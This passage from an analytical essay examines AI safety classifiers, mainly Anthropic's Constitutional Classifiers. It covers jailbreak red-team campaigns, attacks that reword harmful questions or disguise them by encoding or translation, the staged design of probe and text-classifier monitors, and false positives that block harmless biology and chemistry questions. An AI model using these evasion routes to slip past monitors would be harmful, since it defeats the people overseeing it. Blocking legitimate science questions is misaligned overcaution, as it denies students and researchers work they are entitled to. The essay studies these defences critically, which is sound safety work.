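| Harmful examples translated | Harmless examples translated | Share of French examples that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
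| 600 | 0 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 75% |
| 600 | 600 | 50% |

In the first row, the rule "French means harmful" correctly labels every French example. Training data like this led an early version of HaloGuard to flag a remark in Chinese about the weather. The last row is the only one in which the language carries no information about the label. The balance also has to hold within each topic. If the harmful French examples are all about chemistry and the harmless ones are all about cooking, a classifier can still learn to flag any chemistry question in French.

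Sharma and colleagues transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones, at least for their first prototype. They don't report whether each transformation was equally common in both groups, and they describe the data for their later system only in general terms.

The jailbreaks from the third step are less well balanced by harmless examples. The pipeline can add about as many harmless conversations on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. These match the jailbreaks in topic but not in form, so a classifier could still learn to treat the form as a sign of harm. The effect may be small, since the jailbreaks and these harmless conversations generally make up less than 2% of the training data. The later system used neither, because the harmless conversations were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels less reliable.

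The developers deliberately train the classifiers to use encoding as a cue, flagging any attempt to communicate in code, whatever the message is about. This is a reasonable policy for a system that can't check what it can't read, but it means that, as in Bassani and Sanchez's test, catching encoded text doesn't show that a classifier understands it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, at a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when trained on more data or on more kinds of transformation. Larger classifiers also did better. But none of these experiments compares transforming only the harmful examples with transforming both harmful and harmless ones, which would be the most direct test of whether balance prevents the shortcut.

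### Results from 2025

For the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained chemical weapons classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and used them to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined published jailbreaks, new ones and text transformations to build prompts around ten harmful questions, and dropped any prompt that failed even on a model without safety training. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 such prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

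Sharma and colleagues also tested the system on 5,681 held-out attempts, which used jailbreaks and transformations absent from the augmented training data, and report that it refused over 95% of them. The figures may still be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds partly by how well the classifiers did on their jailbreak dataset.

However, a low success rate for jailbreaks doesn't directly measure how much a classifier relies on surface cues, because a classifier that treated every disguise as a sign of harm would also block nearly all of these prompts. Such a rule might barely raise refusals in ordinary traffic, since few people disguise harmless requests. If one conversation in a thousand contained a disguised harmless request and the classifier blocked every one, the refusal rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. A better test would put harmless questions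 through the same transformations and count how many the system blocks. For translation, ordinary traffic would be enough, because many people write harmless messages in other languages. Comparing refusal rates between languages would help show whether the classifier uses language as a cue.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

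False positives were much more common in advanced chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding, because larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. That explanation is compatible with reliance on vocabulary, since a classifier that can't follow advanced chemistry has few other cues to use.

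The human tests used different versions of the system. In the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

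But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so its resistance is weak evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A later version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% and let through fewer of the participants' prompts. That comparison is biased toward the later version, because the participants hadn't written those prompts to defeat that version.

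Many of the prototype's most successful challengers reworded the questions to sound harmless. The classifiers may have relied on explicit wording, as in a failed paraphrase test. But Sharma and colleagues think the automatic grader often gave credit for general information, so the rewording may also have removed much of the harm.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

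### Reading the prompt and the response together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original system's two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the response alongside it as the model writes. Further testing had found attacks that looked harmless to classifiers that judged the prompt and the response separately. The same response can be harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, so reading both gives the classifier evidence that neither text contains alone.

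Reading the prompt along with the response could also introduce a new error, since the exchange classifier might flag a safe response because the prompt is unsafe, as WildGuard often did.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the stronger classifier receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

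In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude's hidden states. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it gets answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computation, relative to the first | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
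|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

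The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final campaign's roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody found one in the campaign against the version with two text classifiers either, but experts working outside that campaign found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

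Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the original was an increase of 0.38 percentage points over an unprotected model in a small sample, while 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged during a month of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older system refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it.

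### Why combining classifiers can help

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system combines two scores:

combined score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · text classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, and a harmful exchange gets 3 from the probe and −1 from the text classifier. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the system blocks it even though the text classifier alone would have let it through. If the same misleading cue causes both the probe and the text classifier to give −1, the combined score is −1 and the system lets the exchange through.

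Averaging the two classifiers' scores helps more when their errors differ more. Suppose each classifier gets 100 of 1,000 exchanges wrong, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. If those errors have correlation ρ, averaging the scores multiplies the spread by √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Correlation between errors | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 after averaging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
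| 0.8 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 69 |
| 0 | 35 |

The second classifier cuts the number of wrong verdicts by almost two thirds if its errors are independent of the first's. It still helps if the errors are partly independent, but adds nothing if their correlation is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data. Scores from the probe and the text classifier agreed less than scores from two text classifiers did. The probe and text classifier together also stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than the two text classifiers together. They chose the best weights for combining the scores using the same exchanges, which slightly favors the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

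The probe may still share some shortcuts with the text classifier. Both learned from the same synthetic data, and the probe's training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. If a disguise correlates with the harmful label in that data, both could learn to rely on it, and combining them would give little protection. Unlike the probes that failed on new datasets, this one did well on attacks from new people. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it may react more strongly to topic.

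The probe's training includes a safeguard against relying on single words. The probe scores every token, and training averages each score with those of the 15 tokens before it. If one alarming word scores 8 and the other 15 tokens score −2 each, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. At a fixed refusal rate, probes trained without this averaging let through more attacks.

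### False positives in current Claude models

Anthropic sometimes makes its classifiers broad on purpose. Claude Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to accept many false positives rather than delay the release. The breadth was a policy decision, not a learned shortcut, but it blocked students' harmless questions just as a shortcut would.

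In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says, without giving detection rates, that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop comes from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower definition of what to block.

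False positives can also distort measurements of what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5's safeguards reduced its score on the GPQA Diamond questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still flag requests more often than Claude Opus 5's. The newest version, Fable 5.2, also has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model with different safeguards. This avoids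 some false positives without requiring the classifier to tell a researcher from an attacker by text alone.

Anthropic also updates its classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak. In July 2026, it gave Fable 5 a classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This result is little evidence of how the classifier handles other techniques, or harmless requests that resemble the reported one.

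In a newer layer, Claude assesses each conversation after it responds. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that on Fable 5 this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they can't reveal harm that both miss. The new layer has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is better evidence that it makes different errors. But Claude is assessing a conversation it took part in, so a jailbreak that worked on its response might also work on its assessment.
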